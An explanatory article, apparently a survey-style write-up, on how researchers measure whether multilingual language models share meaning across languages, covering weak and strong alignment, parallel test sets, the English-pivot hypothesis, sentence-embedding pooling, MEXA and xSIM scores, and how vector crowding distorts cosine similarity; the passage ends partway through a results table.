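# Testing whether language models share meaning across languages, beyond sentence-embedding similarity

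## What does it mean for a model to share meaning across languages?

Cross-lingual alignment is the degree to which a multilingual language model treats the same meaning the same way across languages. The idea predates chatbots, and much of its appeal was practical. If a model represents Swahili and English similarly, engineers can train it on a task with English examples, which are plentiful, and use it for that task in Swahili, where examples are scarce.

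A model can be asked "What is the main religion in Thailand?" in English and "Dini kuu nchini Thailand ni ipi?" in Swahili. The easiest test is to compare its answers, which should be "Buddhism" and "Ubuddha". Anyone who has the model's files can also record the numbers inside it while it runs, and check whether the two questions produce similar numbers partway through, or whether the same parts of the network produce both answers. These three comparisons test different things, and mistaking one for another causes a good deal of confusion.

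Testing Swahili has practical value. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of the language knowledge behind early reading lessons, has 137 scored questions in English and 135 in Swahili. The strongest models score above 90%, but fewer models reach any given accuracy in Swahili than in English, and the gap is wider among the small, cheap models that a poor school could run.

### Tokens, layers and vectors

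A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Llama 2, a 2023 model family from Meta that much of this research uses, has a list of 32,000 tokens. The model looks up each token in a table to get a vector, which is a long row of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state. The smallest Llama 2 has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, and the largest has 80 layers and hidden states of 8,192 numbers.

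In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a feedforward step then processes each token separately. The feedforward step consists of many units called neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the hidden state. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) adopts a common interpretation in which the fixed vectors encode concepts and the activations measure how strongly the model uses each one.

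An encoder processes a whole text and returns vectors that represent it, which other programs use for search or classification. Artetxe and Schwenk (2018), in *Massively Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer and Beyond*, built one for 93 languages. They trained a translation system on 223 million parallel sentences, which are translations of one another in different languages, and then discarded the decoder, the part that generated the translations. A decoder-only model, the kind behind chatbots, processes text from left to right, so a token's hidden state can depend only on that token and the ones before it. To predict the next token, a final step called unembedding turns the last hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

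The usual way to compare two vectors u and v is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, regardless of their lengths. Pearson correlation compares two lists of paired measurements. It is 1 when the plotted pairs fall exactly on a rising straight line, −1 when they fall exactly on a descending one, and 0 when there is no linear relation. It equals the cosine similarity of the two lists after subtracting each list's average from its values. Papers in this field often use both. For example, *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2026) uses cosine similarity to compare sentences and Pearson correlation to check whether languages with higher alignment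 scores also get higher task scores.

### Weak and strong alignment

Cross-lingual alignment is about matching meanings across languages. It is separate from the better-known sense of "alignment" in AI, which is getting a system to pursue the goals people want, so a model with terrible goals could still have a great deal of cross-lingual alignment. Hämmerl, Libovický and Fraser (2024) call the word overloaded and set the goal-related sense aside in their survey, *Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment*.

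The survey gives the idea a weak and a strong form. Suppose uᵢ is the vector for a word or sentence in one language, vᵢ is the vector for its translation, and s is a measure of similarity such as cosine. Weak alignment requires that

s(uᵢ, vᵢ) > s(uᵢ, vⱼ) for every j ≠ i,

so that among all the items in the other language, the translation is the nearest. Strong alignment requires the translation to beat the rivals in the item's own language as well:

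s(uᵢ, vᵢ) > s(uᵢ, uⱼ) for every j ≠ i.

The score is then the share of pairs for which a condition holds. *Multilingual Transformer Encoders* (2022) illustrates the difference between weak and strong alignment with the English words "fast" and "slow" and the French "rapide" and "lent". As a hypothetical example, suppose "fast" has a similarity of 0.62 to "rapide", 0.55 to "lent" and 0.80 to "slow". The pair "fast" and "rapide" is weakly aligned because "fast" is closer to "rapide" than to "lent", but it is not strongly aligned because "fast" is even closer to its English opposite, "slow".

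Weak alignment can therefore be high even in a model that separates its languages. If all the French vectors lie in one region and all the English ones in another, the French vector nearest to each English word may still be the right translation. *Exploring the Relationship between Alignment and Cross-lingual Transfer in Multilingual Transformers* (2023) raises this objection to weak alignment scores and finds that strong alignment correlates better with cross-lingual transfer.

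More strong alignment is not always better. *LAReQA* (2020) is a benchmark that requires strong alignment, because a system must find the answer to a question in a pool of texts in many languages. The embedding model that came closest to strong alignment got worse at finding answers within a single language. In models that generate text, according to the survey, hidden states that contain too little information about the language can lead the model to reply in the wrong one. A decoder-only model therefore has to represent "Buddhism" and "Ubuddha" differently somewhere before the output.

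Papers also use these terms differently. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) uses "weak alignment" to mean that similarity should rise steadily with relatedness of meaning, with no requirement about translations. Hämmerl and colleagues also offer a second view of alignment, under which two languages are aligned if a classifier trained on one works on the other. The classifier can work on both languages even when the full vectors are far apart, provided it finds some subset of directions in which the task matters more than the language.

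### The test sets

Testing whether a model shares meaning across languages requires parallel text. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) introduced FLORES-200, a set of 3,001 sentences from English-language Wikimedia projects, professionally translated into about 200 languages.

The Tatoeba test set, from Artetxe and Schwenk, pairs English sentences with their translations in other languages, up to 1,000 for each language. A system must find each sentence's translation by nearest neighbour, which tests weak alignment. Their encoder picked the wrong French sentence for 4.4% of the English ones and the wrong Swahili sentence for 45.6%, although it had only 390 Swahili sentences to choose from.

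*The Belebele Benchmark* (Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues, 2023) tests reading comprehension with 900 four-option questions about passages from FLORES-200. People translated the questions, so the same test exists in 122 language variants. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) introduced MGSM, which tests arithmetic with 250 school maths problems in English and ten other languages, including Swahili.

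Sentences labelled "parallel" may not mean the same thing. In *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) asked one native speaker of each of four languages to check the first 50 sentences of the current FLORES release. The checkers passed 34 sentences in Japanese, 27 in Asante Twi, 12 in South Azerbaijani and one in Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar. Many of the faults were in spelling or style, and one reader per language is thin evidence, but 13 of the Jinghpaw sentences had errors serious enough to make them unusable. Some problems are not the translators' fault. For example, Jinghpaw has no native word for "spring" because its speakers live where there are not four seasons. A low alignment score for such a language may reflect the translation as much as the model.

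### English as a pivot

Models like Llama 2, whose training text is 89.7% English, can still handle other languages. One explanation is that they use English as a pivot, converting the input into something like English, working on that, and converting back at the end. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky et al., 2024) was the first paper to look for this systematically inside a model.

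They used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding step to a middle layer to show which token the model would predict if it stopped there. This is possible because hidden states have the same shape after every layer. They wrote prompts with one obvious next word. One prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur", and the model has to supply the Chinese for "flower". They chose words that are a single token in both Chinese and English so that they could measure the probability of each version directly.

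In the first 40 layers of the largest Llama 2, the lens assigned nearly equal probability to all 32,000 tokens. From about layer 41 to layer 70, the most probable word was the English version of the correct word. The Chinese word became the most probable only in the last ten layers. The same order appeared in the smaller models, and with German, French and Russian as the target language.

Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers work in a "concept space" shared by all languages, which lies nearer to English words because English dominated the training. They don't conclude that the model translates into English and thinks there. Most of what a middle-layer hidden state contains points in directions that have little to do with output tokens, and the logit lens doesn't show those. They tested only one-word answers, and mainly one model family.

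The pivot is a hypothesis with two versions, one about English words and one about concepts with an English tilt. Later work has tested both, with mixed results. Al Ali and colleagues count their translation scores as support. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) are more doubtful in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*. They applied several probes to the same hidden states, in up to 12 models and 27 languages, and the probes gave different results for which language the states resembled. The logit lens results leaned towards English. A probe that matched each state to a language's cluster of vectors found much less English, at least in models with a moderate amount of multilingual training. In Apertus, the most multilingual of the three models they followed closely on a translation task, even the decoded signal showed little English. Nobody can observe a model's "internal language" directly,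 so there is no independent way to check which probe is right.

### Three claims that can come apart

People use these tests to support three kinds of claim: that a sentence and its translation have similar hidden states (representation), that the same parts of the network produce the output in both languages (mechanism), and that the model gives the same answers, or does equally well, in both (behaviour). *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of methods for comparing networks, separates measures of internal activations from measures of output and warns that each gives only a partial view. Neither kind of measure settles the claim about mechanism. Testing that claim requires changing a part of the network and checking whether the output changes in both languages.

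Similar representations do not require shared parts, because they arise even in networks that have no parts in common. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) compared three encoders of the same design, one trained only on English, one only on Chinese and one only on French, and found that their sentence embeddings had a similar internal structure.

Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, reproduced the effect in a controlled experiment. They built pairs of artificial languages whose grammars shared abstract upper-level rules but differed in the lower-level rules that produce the tokens. Small transformers trained separately on the two languages still arranged matching sentences in similar neighbourhoods, most of all in the middle layers. The researchers call this similarity, and reserve "alignment"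 for cases where both languages use the same coordinates, so that a classifier fitted to one works unchanged on the other. A single model can have similarity without alignment. In their idealised network, the two languages occupy separate, orthogonal blocks of coordinates, so the cosine between a sentence and its translation would be zero, although the two sets of representations have nearly the same shape in the middle layers. They found that shared coordinates emerged when the training data contained enough sentences that mixed the languages.

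A model can also process a question in much the same way across languages and still answer differently. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, prompts such as "The main religion in Thailand is" in several languages and used the logit lens to follow how the answer formed. The model got 21.3% right. In 21.7% of the failures, the correct English answer had formed by around layer 21, but the correct word in the prompt's language never became the top prediction. In the other failures, the English answer did not form either. The model could often produce the right words, since it translated 56.1% of the answers correctly when asked directly. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) also traces many wrong answers to the final switch into the target language. If the logit lens is reliable, a test of the middle layers would have passed some of these cases even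 though the model's final answer was wrong.

A model can also give matching answers in two languages without sharing meaning between them, simply because it is accurate in both. If a model gets 95 of 100 questions right in English and 95 right in Spanish, its answers must agree on at least 90 of them, even if it processes the two languages separately. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *What if I ask in alia lingua?*, use this example to argue for a measure that discounts the agreement accuracy alone would produce. Without that correction, two separate models, one English and one Spanish, would pass the test just as easily.

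## How is alignment scored from sentence embeddings?

The claim about representation is easier to test than the claims about mechanism and behaviour, because it needs only parallel sentences and a copy of the model. Researchers usually run each sentence through the model, choose a layer, pool the hidden states of the tokens into one vector called the sentence embedding, and compare it with the embedding of the translation. They then combine the comparisons into one score per language, usually for that language against English. Researchers make different choices at almost every step, and some of these choices change which model or language scores higher.

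### Sentences and layers

Most of this work uses FLORES-200. In *MEXA*, Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024) proposed a score of the same name, computed from the first 100 FLORES sentences in each language. They also assembled 103 Bible verses in 1,401 combinations of language and script, covering many languages that FLORES lacks. The Bible is awkward test material because some translations use old spelling, the Arabic often has diacritics that modern writers leave out, and the verses don't always match exactly. BOUQuET, a newer set with a wider range of subjects and styles, had 275 complete languages when *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (2026) used it.

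A 12-token sentence in a 32-layer model produces 384 hidden states, one for each token at each layer, and the same model can look well or badly aligned depending on the layer used. Kargaran and colleagues plotted sentence embeddings from Llama 3.1 8B at three depths. Before the first layer and after the last, the sentences grouped by language. After layer 13, most languages had mixed together, and only those with very little text on the web still formed their own clusters.

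### Pooling the tokens

With encoders, researchers often take the unweighted mean of the hidden states. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, for instance, averages those of the eighth layer. This is reasonable because each token's hidden state in an encoder can depend on the whole sentence.

In a decoder-only model, causal attention lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The question "Dini kuu nchini Thailand ni ipi?" begins with "Dini" (religion) and ends with the question word "ipi". The hidden state for "Dini" would be the same whatever followed it. In the English version, "religion" follows "What is the main", so its hidden state already reflects part of the question. A plain mean gives early vectors, which reflect little of the sentence, the same weight as later ones, and Kargaran and colleagues argue that this biases the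 embedding towards a sentence's first words.

Muennighoff (2022), in *SGPT*, proposed a position-weighted mean to correct for this. For a sentence of T tokens with hidden states h₁ to h_T, the embedding is

v = Σ wₜhₜ, where wₜ = t / (1 + 2 + … + T).

In a four-token sentence the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Muennighoff found that this weighted mean beat both the plain mean and the last token in models fine-tuned to match related English sentences. Without that fine-tuning, the decoder-only models did far worse than encoders, so using the method on an ordinary language model needs other evidence.

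Another option is to use the last token alone, since it is the only one that can draw on the whole sentence. But the model also uses that token to predict the next one. Kargaran and colleagues found this to be a problem with Bible verses, which models have often memorised. In a large open collection of training text, exact Bible sentences appeared on average in 92 times as many documents as exact FLORES sentences. They suspect that the last token of a memorised verse is geared more towards predicting the exact token that follows in the memorised text, and reflects less of the verse itself.

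A prompt can make the last token's hidden state a better sentence embedding. In *Scaling Sentence Embeddings with Large Language Models*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023) put each sentence into the template 'This sentence: "[text]" means in one word: "' and took the hidden state at the end. Without "in one word", the most likely next word is often "The", and the vector points towards that word. With the phrase included, the vector for "A jockey riding a horse" was closest to the word "equestrian". The template improved every size of OPT, a family of decoder-only models, on an English test of sentence similarity.

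The template is in English, so wrapping a Swahili sentence in it puts some English into the Swahili embedding. Translating the template properly into dozens of languages is a lot of work. Al Ali and colleagues avoid this by showing the model five short descriptions in the test sentence's own language, each followed by the thing described, and then giving the test sentence as a sixth description. The embedding is the hidden state at the point where the model would name the thing.

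None of these methods is clearly the right one. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment for Decoder-Only Models using MoE Routers*, Bandarkar, Peng and colleagues (2026) note that a decoder-only model has no natural sentence vector, and they doubt that either the last token or the mean reliably represents a whole sentence. Averaging can cancel out features that different tokens encode in different directions. They work with mixture-of-experts models, where a router in each layer sends each token to a few of many feedforward blocks, and they average the routers' choices instead of the hidden states. Training one small model to match those averages across languages raised its mean benchmark score in Hungarian from 37.4 to 38.1, while training it to match averaged hidden states lowered the score to 36.9. This is only weak evidence against scoring alignment with averaged hidden states, because the comparison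 covered just two languages and tested training rather than scoring.

### Comparing the vectors

Suppose there are n sentences in some language and n English translations. Let c_ij be the cosine similarity between sentence i and English sentence j. These numbers form a square table, with the true translations on the diagonal. The simplest score is the mean cosine, the average of the diagonal:

mean cosine = (1/n) Σ c_ii.

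A score computed only from the diagonal of the similarity matrix, which holds each sentence's similarity to its translation, can't show whether a sentence is closer to its translation than to an unrelated sentence. Retrieval scores also use the other cells. They test weak alignment by counting how often a sentence's nearest English sentence is its translation.

Retrieval came from the search for translation pairs in large text collections, to be used as training data for translation systems. Artetxe and Schwenk (2018), in *Margin-based Parallel Corpus Mining with Multilingual Sentence Embeddings*, showed why raw cosines work poorly for this. One French sentence, a list of farm products including tea, camphor and silk, had a cosine of 0.818 with an English sentence about wheat, potatoes and cotton. Another French sentence had a cosine of 0.737 with its correct translation, so any cut-off that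 kept the right pair would keep the wrong one too. But three other English candidates for the first sentence also scored above 0.80, while the next-best candidate for the second scored 0.499.

Their remedy was to judge a pair by its margin over the neighbours. For a sentence x and a candidate y, let a = cos(x, y), and let

b = (1/2k) [Σ cos(x, z) over the k nearest neighbours z of x + Σ cos(y, z) over the k nearest neighbours z of y],

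where the neighbours always come from the other language and k is normally 4. The "absolute" version of the score is just a, the "distance" version is a − b, and the "ratio" version is a / b. On a test of finding English–German translation pairs, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 77.0 with plain cosine to 94.4 with the distance version and 94.8 with the ratio.

Much of that gain came from making a single cut-off work for every sentence. An alignment test has no cut-off, because it only checks whether each sentence's best-scoring candidate is its translation. In the distance version, the part of b that depends on x is the same for every candidate, so it cannot affect the choice. The part that depends on y still can, because it penalises English sentences that are close to many sentences.

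The resulting error rate is usually called xSIM, but papers calculate it differently. *Bitext Mining Using Distilled Sentence Representations for Low-Resource Languages* (2022) uses the distance margin, while *SONAR* (2023) uses plain cosine. Al Ali and colleagues report accuracy instead of error, and their formula takes each sentence's neighbours from its own language. Anyone comparing xSIM figures between papers should check which version each paper used.

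MEXA is stricter than one-way retrieval. It counts a sentence only if its similarity to its translation is the highest in both its row and its column:

MEXA = (1/n) Σ 1[c_ii > c_ij and c_ii > c_ji for every j ≠ i],

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This amounts to weak alignment in both directions at once, with no comparison between sentences in the same language.

Two made-up languages show how far the mean cosine and MEXA can disagree. For each language, the rows are three sentences and the columns are their English translations.

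| Language A | English 1 | English 2 | English 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence 1 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Sentence 2 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sentence 3 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

| Language B | English 1 | English 2 | English 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence 1 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Sentence 2 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Sentence 3 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.43 |

The mean cosine for A is (0.91 + 0.87 + 0.92) / 3 = 0.90. For B it is (0.45 + 0.41 + 0.43) / 3 = 0.43, so by this score A is far better aligned. MEXA ranks B higher. In A, sentences 1 and 3 pass, but sentence 2 is closer to both of the wrong English sentences (0.89 and 0.90) than to its own translation (0.87), so A scores 2/3. In B, every sentence is clearly closer to its own translation than to the wrong ones, so B scores 3/3.

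The reversal comes from the off-diagonal cells, which average 0.87 in A, barely below the 0.90 for true translations, and about 0.20 in B. A margin doesn't fix the match for A's second sentence either. With k = 2, the distance version gives −0.015 for the right translation and a higher score, −0.0025, for English 3. Tables like A occur in real models, which is why Kargaran and colleagues avoid raw cosines. But their score counts a translation that wins by 0.001 as much as one that wins by 0.5.

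### Chance, and how hard the test is

If the similarities were random numbers, a sentence would pass MEXA with probability 1/(2n − 1), the chance that its diagonal cell is the largest of the 2n − 1 cells in its row and column. With three sentences that chance is 1/5, and if the sentences are treated as independent, a random table would score 2/3 or better about one time in ten. With 100 sentences the chance per sentence is 1/199, and Kargaran and colleagues calculate a probability of 0.00016 that five or more pass. Even a MEXA score of 0.05 on 100 sentences is therefore very unlikely to occur by chance.

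The wrong answers in a retrieval test are usually sentences about something else, so a model may need only a rough idea of the topic to reject them. *Making Sentence Embeddings Robust to User-Generated Content* (2024) reports this criticism of xSIM and describes xSIM++, which responds by adding altered copies of the English sentences to the pool. A copy might have a different number, name or causal relation. The copies make the English pool about 44 times larger. They exist only for English, so xSIM++ can test a search from Swahili into English but not the reverse.

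### Does MEXA track performance?

Kargaran and colleagues wanted an easy way to estimate how well a model handles a language that has no benchmark. They checked MEXA on nine pre-trained models: four generations of Llama at 7 or 8 billion parameters, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, two versions of Gemma, Mistral and OLMo. They took accuracy from three multiple-choice benchmarks: Belebele in 116 languages other than English, and translated versions of MMLU (exam questions, 33 languages) and ARC (school science, 31 languages). For each model, they computed the Pearson correlation between MEXA and accuracy across languages.

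They combined the scores from all of a model's layers into one, trying both the mean over layers and the highest layer, and the choice matters. The table gives their FLORES results for six of the models, averaged over languages, using the position-weighted mean.

| Model | MEXA, mean of layers | MEXA, best layer | Belebele, other languages | Belebele, English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 0.72 | 71% | 92% |
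| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.41 | 0.77 | 77% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 | 0.65 | 57% | 88% |
| Mistral 0.3 7B | 0.26 | 0.47 | 45% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.09 | 0.25 | 30% | 48% |
| OLMo 1.7 7B | 0.04 | 0.20 | 36% | 77% |

Gemma 2 scores as better aligned than the large Llama 3.1 when scores are averaged over layers, but the order reverses, in agreement with the benchmark, when each model is scored by its best layer. For comparing languages within one model, the position-weighted mean of tokens combined with the mean of layers did best overall, and Kargaran and colleagues made it the default. With this method, the correlation averaged 0.93 using FLORES text and 0.88 using the Bible, or 0.90 overall, with individual results from 0.74 to 0.99. They chose the default using these same benchmarks, so 0.90 is probably slightly too high.

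Last-token embeddings also averaged 0.93 on FLORES with the mean of layers, but fell to 0.77 on the Bible, which fits the suspicion about memorised verses.

MEXA measures closeness to English, so a model that is bad at English can have a decent score and still do badly in every language. Llama 2 has higher MEXA scores than OLMo but lower accuracy outside English. To estimate accuracy, Kargaran and colleagues multiply MEXA by the model's English accuracy to get an adjusted score, then fit a straight line. For a four-option test, where guessing gives 25%, the ideal line is 0.25 + 0.75 × (adjusted MEXA). Swahili's adjusted best-layer score is 0.73 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.11 in Llama 2 7B, so the ideal line would predict Belebele accuracies of about 80% and 33%.

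The validation covers only tasks that don't require the model to write. It compared the probabilities of four given answers, and a model can do well on this in a language it writes badly, as Kargaran and colleagues acknowledge. They add that a benchmark of ten or so well-resourced languages could not have supported their claim, since MEXA would be high for all of them. The 0.90 therefore mostly reflects how well the score separates well-covered languages from barely covered ones. The MMLU and ARC questions were also mostly machine-translated, so low scores on them in a small language may partly reflect translation errors. Al Ali and colleagues have since compared 27 versions of these alignment scores on translation, classification and reading.

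### Models trained to match translations

Much of the published evidence on alignment scores concerns embedding models, which exist to produce sentence vectors for search and similar uses. Gong (2026) benchmarked 13 of them on 952 words in English and Chinese, including kinship terms, false friends and concepts from Chinese oracle-bone inscriptions of about 1200 BCE. The score, Semantic Affinity, is

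SA = D_intra / (D_intra + D_inter),

where D_intra is the average cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) between different words in one language and D_inter is the average distance between a word and its translation. At 0.5, a word is as far from its translation as from an unrelated word in its own language.

LaBSE, an encoder trained on translation pairs, scored 0.70. Embedding models built on large language models scored about 0.55 to 0.61 and improved little as they grew from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. XLM-R, an encoder trained to fill in missing words in around 100 languages, scored 0.45, meaning that on average it placed translations further apart than unrelated words. Gong concludes that the training objective determines alignment. The best evidence is that mBERT, which has the same architecture as LaBSE but was trained only to fill in missing words, scored 0.50. Single words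 in one language pair are limited evidence for advice on choosing models, but the results for sentences support the same conclusion.

The figures in the table come from *Omnilingual SONAR* (Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026), which tested embedding models on FLORES. They are the percentage of sentences each model matched to the wrong English sentence, averaged over the 80 languages that all the models cover.

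| Model | xSIM error | xSIM++ error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OmniSONAR | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| MEXMA | 0.1 | 7.8 |
| SONAR | 0.2 | 9.9 |
| LaBSE | 1.1 | 16.6 |
| mE5-large | 0.3 | 22.3 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 9.0 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 13.3 | 60.4 |

The top four models all learned from translation pairs. The other three are general-purpose models, for which matching translations is one task among many. xSIM hardly separates the best models any more, but xSIM++ still does.

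Low error rates are what such training should produce. OmniSONAR, the model that Janeiro and colleagues built, started from the weights of Llama 3.2 1B, an ordinary decoder-only model. They trained it first to translate and then to place translations close together. When they extended it to thousands more languages, part of the training minimised, for a sentence with embedding x and N candidate translations with embeddings z₁ to z_N,

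−log [exp(τ cos(x, zᵢ)) / Σₖ exp(τ cos(x, zₖ))],

where zᵢ is the correct translation and τ is a constant. This quantity falls as the correct translation's cosine rises above the others, which is almost exactly what xSIM and MEXA check. A high score shows that the training worked. It is poor evidence about a chatbot, whose training was mainly to predict the next token and never directly rewarded it for giving translations similar vectors.

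Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Steering beyond Language*, tested such a model without the extra training by running FLORES sentences in 18 languages through Llama 2 7B with the one-word prompt. In 36.2% of comparisons, a sentence was closer to an unrelated sentence in its own language than to its translation. These comparisons fail strong alignment, but MEXA would not detect the failure. The method takes the vector from the final layer, where languages separate most.

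They then used parallel sentences in 15 languages to estimate the directions in which translations of the same sentence differ, and removed those directions from the last token's hidden state in the later layers, without changing any weights. The score with the one-word prompt rose from 44 to 97 out of 100 on BUCC, a test of finding translation pairs, and from 13 to 48 on Tatoeba. The model evidently already had much of the information needed to match the translations, but a strong signal of which language the sentence was in obscured it.

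## Why can a high embedding score mislead about a generative model?

A high embedding score can come from the shape of the model's vector space, or from the researcher's choice of tokens, layers and sentences, when the model doesn't actually treat translations alike. Even a sound score only describes how the model processes a sentence it is given, while people mostly use chatbots to generate text.

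### Crowded vectors

In practice, a model's vectors crowd into a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. Unrelated sentences therefore look similar, whereas their cosine would be near 0 if the vectors were spread evenly in all directions.

Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, averaged the cosine similarity of 5,000 random pairs of hidden states from each layer of 21 decoder-only models from five families. At the layers where each model's languages mixed most, the average ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. It was 0.99 in OPT-6.7B, whose training text was almost all English. A mean cosine of 0.95 between Swahili sentences and their translations would therefore be no evidence of alignment in such a model. The appendix of *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026)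 reports that unrelated questions also have an average cosine above 0.90 in several Qwen models.

A simplified example shows what crowding does to the numbers. Suppose every sentence's vector is a part m, which all sentences share, plus a part of its own: x for a Swahili sentence and y for an English one. If x and y have length 1 and are at right angles to m, then

cos(m + x, m + y) = (‖m‖² + x · y) / (‖m‖² + 1).

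Suppose the shared part of the embeddings, m, has ‖m‖² = 9. An unrelated English sentence, with x · y = 0, scores 0.90, and a translation, with x · y = 0.3, scores 0.93. If ‖m‖² is 99, the scores are 0.990 and 0.993. The translation is equally close in meaning in both cases, but the larger shared part reduces the gap between the scores from 0.03 to 0.003.

Crowding can also produce hubs, vectors that are near neighbours of many others. Suppose an unrelated English sentence has an own part of length 0.3 instead of 1. It then lies closer to the centre of the cone, and with ‖m‖² = 9 its cosine with the Swahili sentence is 0.94. It therefore ranks above the correct translation, and it would do so for any other Swahili sentence whose translation also scores 0.93.

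Kargaran and colleagues tested how much this matters for real languages. For each of 116 languages, they averaged the cosine similarity between FLORES sentences and their English translations, and between FLORES sentences and English sentences that didn't match. They used last-token vectors from five layers. Across languages, the two averages had a correlation of 0.92 in Gemma 1 and 0.91 in Llama 1, so languages with high scores for translations mostly had high scores for unrelated sentences too.

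Raw cosine also predicted performance less well than MEXA did. Its correlation with accuracy on Belebele was 0.77 in Gemma 1 and 0.65 in Llama 1, compared with 0.93 and 0.84 for MEXA. A correlation of 0.77 is still substantial. Languages with more training text are probably closer to English as a whole, and that alone would give raw cosine some predictive value.

Crowding is a problem for people measuring a model, but that doesn't make it a defect in the model. Qwen3 and SmolLM3, the two families that did best in Holmström and colleagues' transfer tests, were also among the most crowded.

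### Repairing the cosine

The simplest fix is to use only the ranking of the cosines, as MEXA does. In the example above, when all the own parts have the same length, adding m brings the cosines closer together but doesn't change their order, so the nearest English sentence stays the nearest.

Kargaran and colleagues write that this score also avoids the hub problem, which I think is too generous. If a hub is closer than the right translation, the pair fails, so the score will understate alignment. Margin scores, which come from translation mining, are designed partly to penalise hubs. But when Al Ali and colleagues used them in place of plain nearest-neighbour retrieval, the correlation with Belebele accuracy changed by less than 0.01, so hubs may not matter much for comparing languages.

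Another correction is to subtract a baseline. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* estimates the average cosine between unrelated questions for each model and layer, and subtracts it from every similarity. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026), a study of African languages, uses a "cosine gap", the average similarity of true translations minus that of arbitrary pairs. Both methods put unrelated sentences at about zero, which makes a single model's scores easier to read but doesn't make two models' scores comparable. In the example, the gap for the same translation is 0.03 in the less crowded model and 0.003 in the more crowded one. Dividing each gap by the distance from the baseline to the maximum cosine of 1 (0.10 and 0.01) gives 0.3 in both.

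Mean-centring goes further and removes the shared part before computing any cosine. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis*, used it to compare English and Korean versions of 500 cybersecurity questions. If sᵢ and tᵢ are the hidden states for question i in the two languages, and s̄ and t̄ are each language's average over all the questions, the score is

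mean-centred cosine = (1/N) Σ cos(sᵢ − s̄, tᵢ − t̄).

In the example, subtracting m leaves only x and y. The translation scores 0.3, and both the unrelated sentence and the hub score 0.

Centring also has drawbacks. Park and colleagues centre each language separately, which removes any constant offset between English and Korean. A model that keeps the two languages in separate regions can then score as high as one that mixes them, so the score can't test strong alignment. The averages also come from the test questions, so if every question is about cybersecurity, centring removes part of what the model represents about cybersecurity.

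Centring does not remove every effect of crowding either. In several models, including Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B, Holmström and colleagues found layers where two directions accounted for 98% of the variation around the mean. In those layers, a mean-centred cosine would mostly reflect those two directions out of thousands. Park and colleagues also measured SmolLM3-3B, but they took hidden states from a single token position, where the pattern may differ. *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) found that the token vectors within a sentence were slightly more crowded in multilingual models than in monolingual ones, even after centring, and that the difference grew in later layers.

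Those two directions can distort more elaborate scores too. One published method keeps only the directions with the most variation, then counts how often a token resembles another language more than its own. It gave Qwen3-8B a score of 0.90, which suggests that the model's languages are thoroughly mixed. But when Holmström and colleagues trained classifiers to identify each token's language at such layers, those using only the main directions did no better than chance, while those using the remaining directions were right 96–99% of the time. The method had discarded the directions that contained the language information. It also gave 0.03 to both XGLM-4.5B, a multilingual model, and OPT-6.7B, a mostly English one. Yet after fine-tuning on English tasks, XGLM averaged 55% on those tasks in other languages and OPT averaged 41%.

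Scores based on nearest neighbours were more robust. Holmström and colleagues computed one from how often a token's five nearest neighbours belong to other languages. When they subtracted the overall mean and recomputed the score, it changed by an average of 0.003 across the 21 models.

### Pooling and layers

Al Ali and colleagues' results depend heavily on how tokens are combined into a sentence vector. The table gives the correlation, across 44 languages, between alignment with English and accuracy on Belebele. "Retrieval" means plain nearest-neighbour accuracy, and "weighted" means the position-weighted mean. A dash marks a figure they don't report.

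| Model | Cosine, last token | Cosine, mean | Cosine, weighted | Retrieval, last token | Retrieval, mean | Retrieval, weighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 14B base | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3 14B instruct | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 3 12B base | 0.32 | – | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
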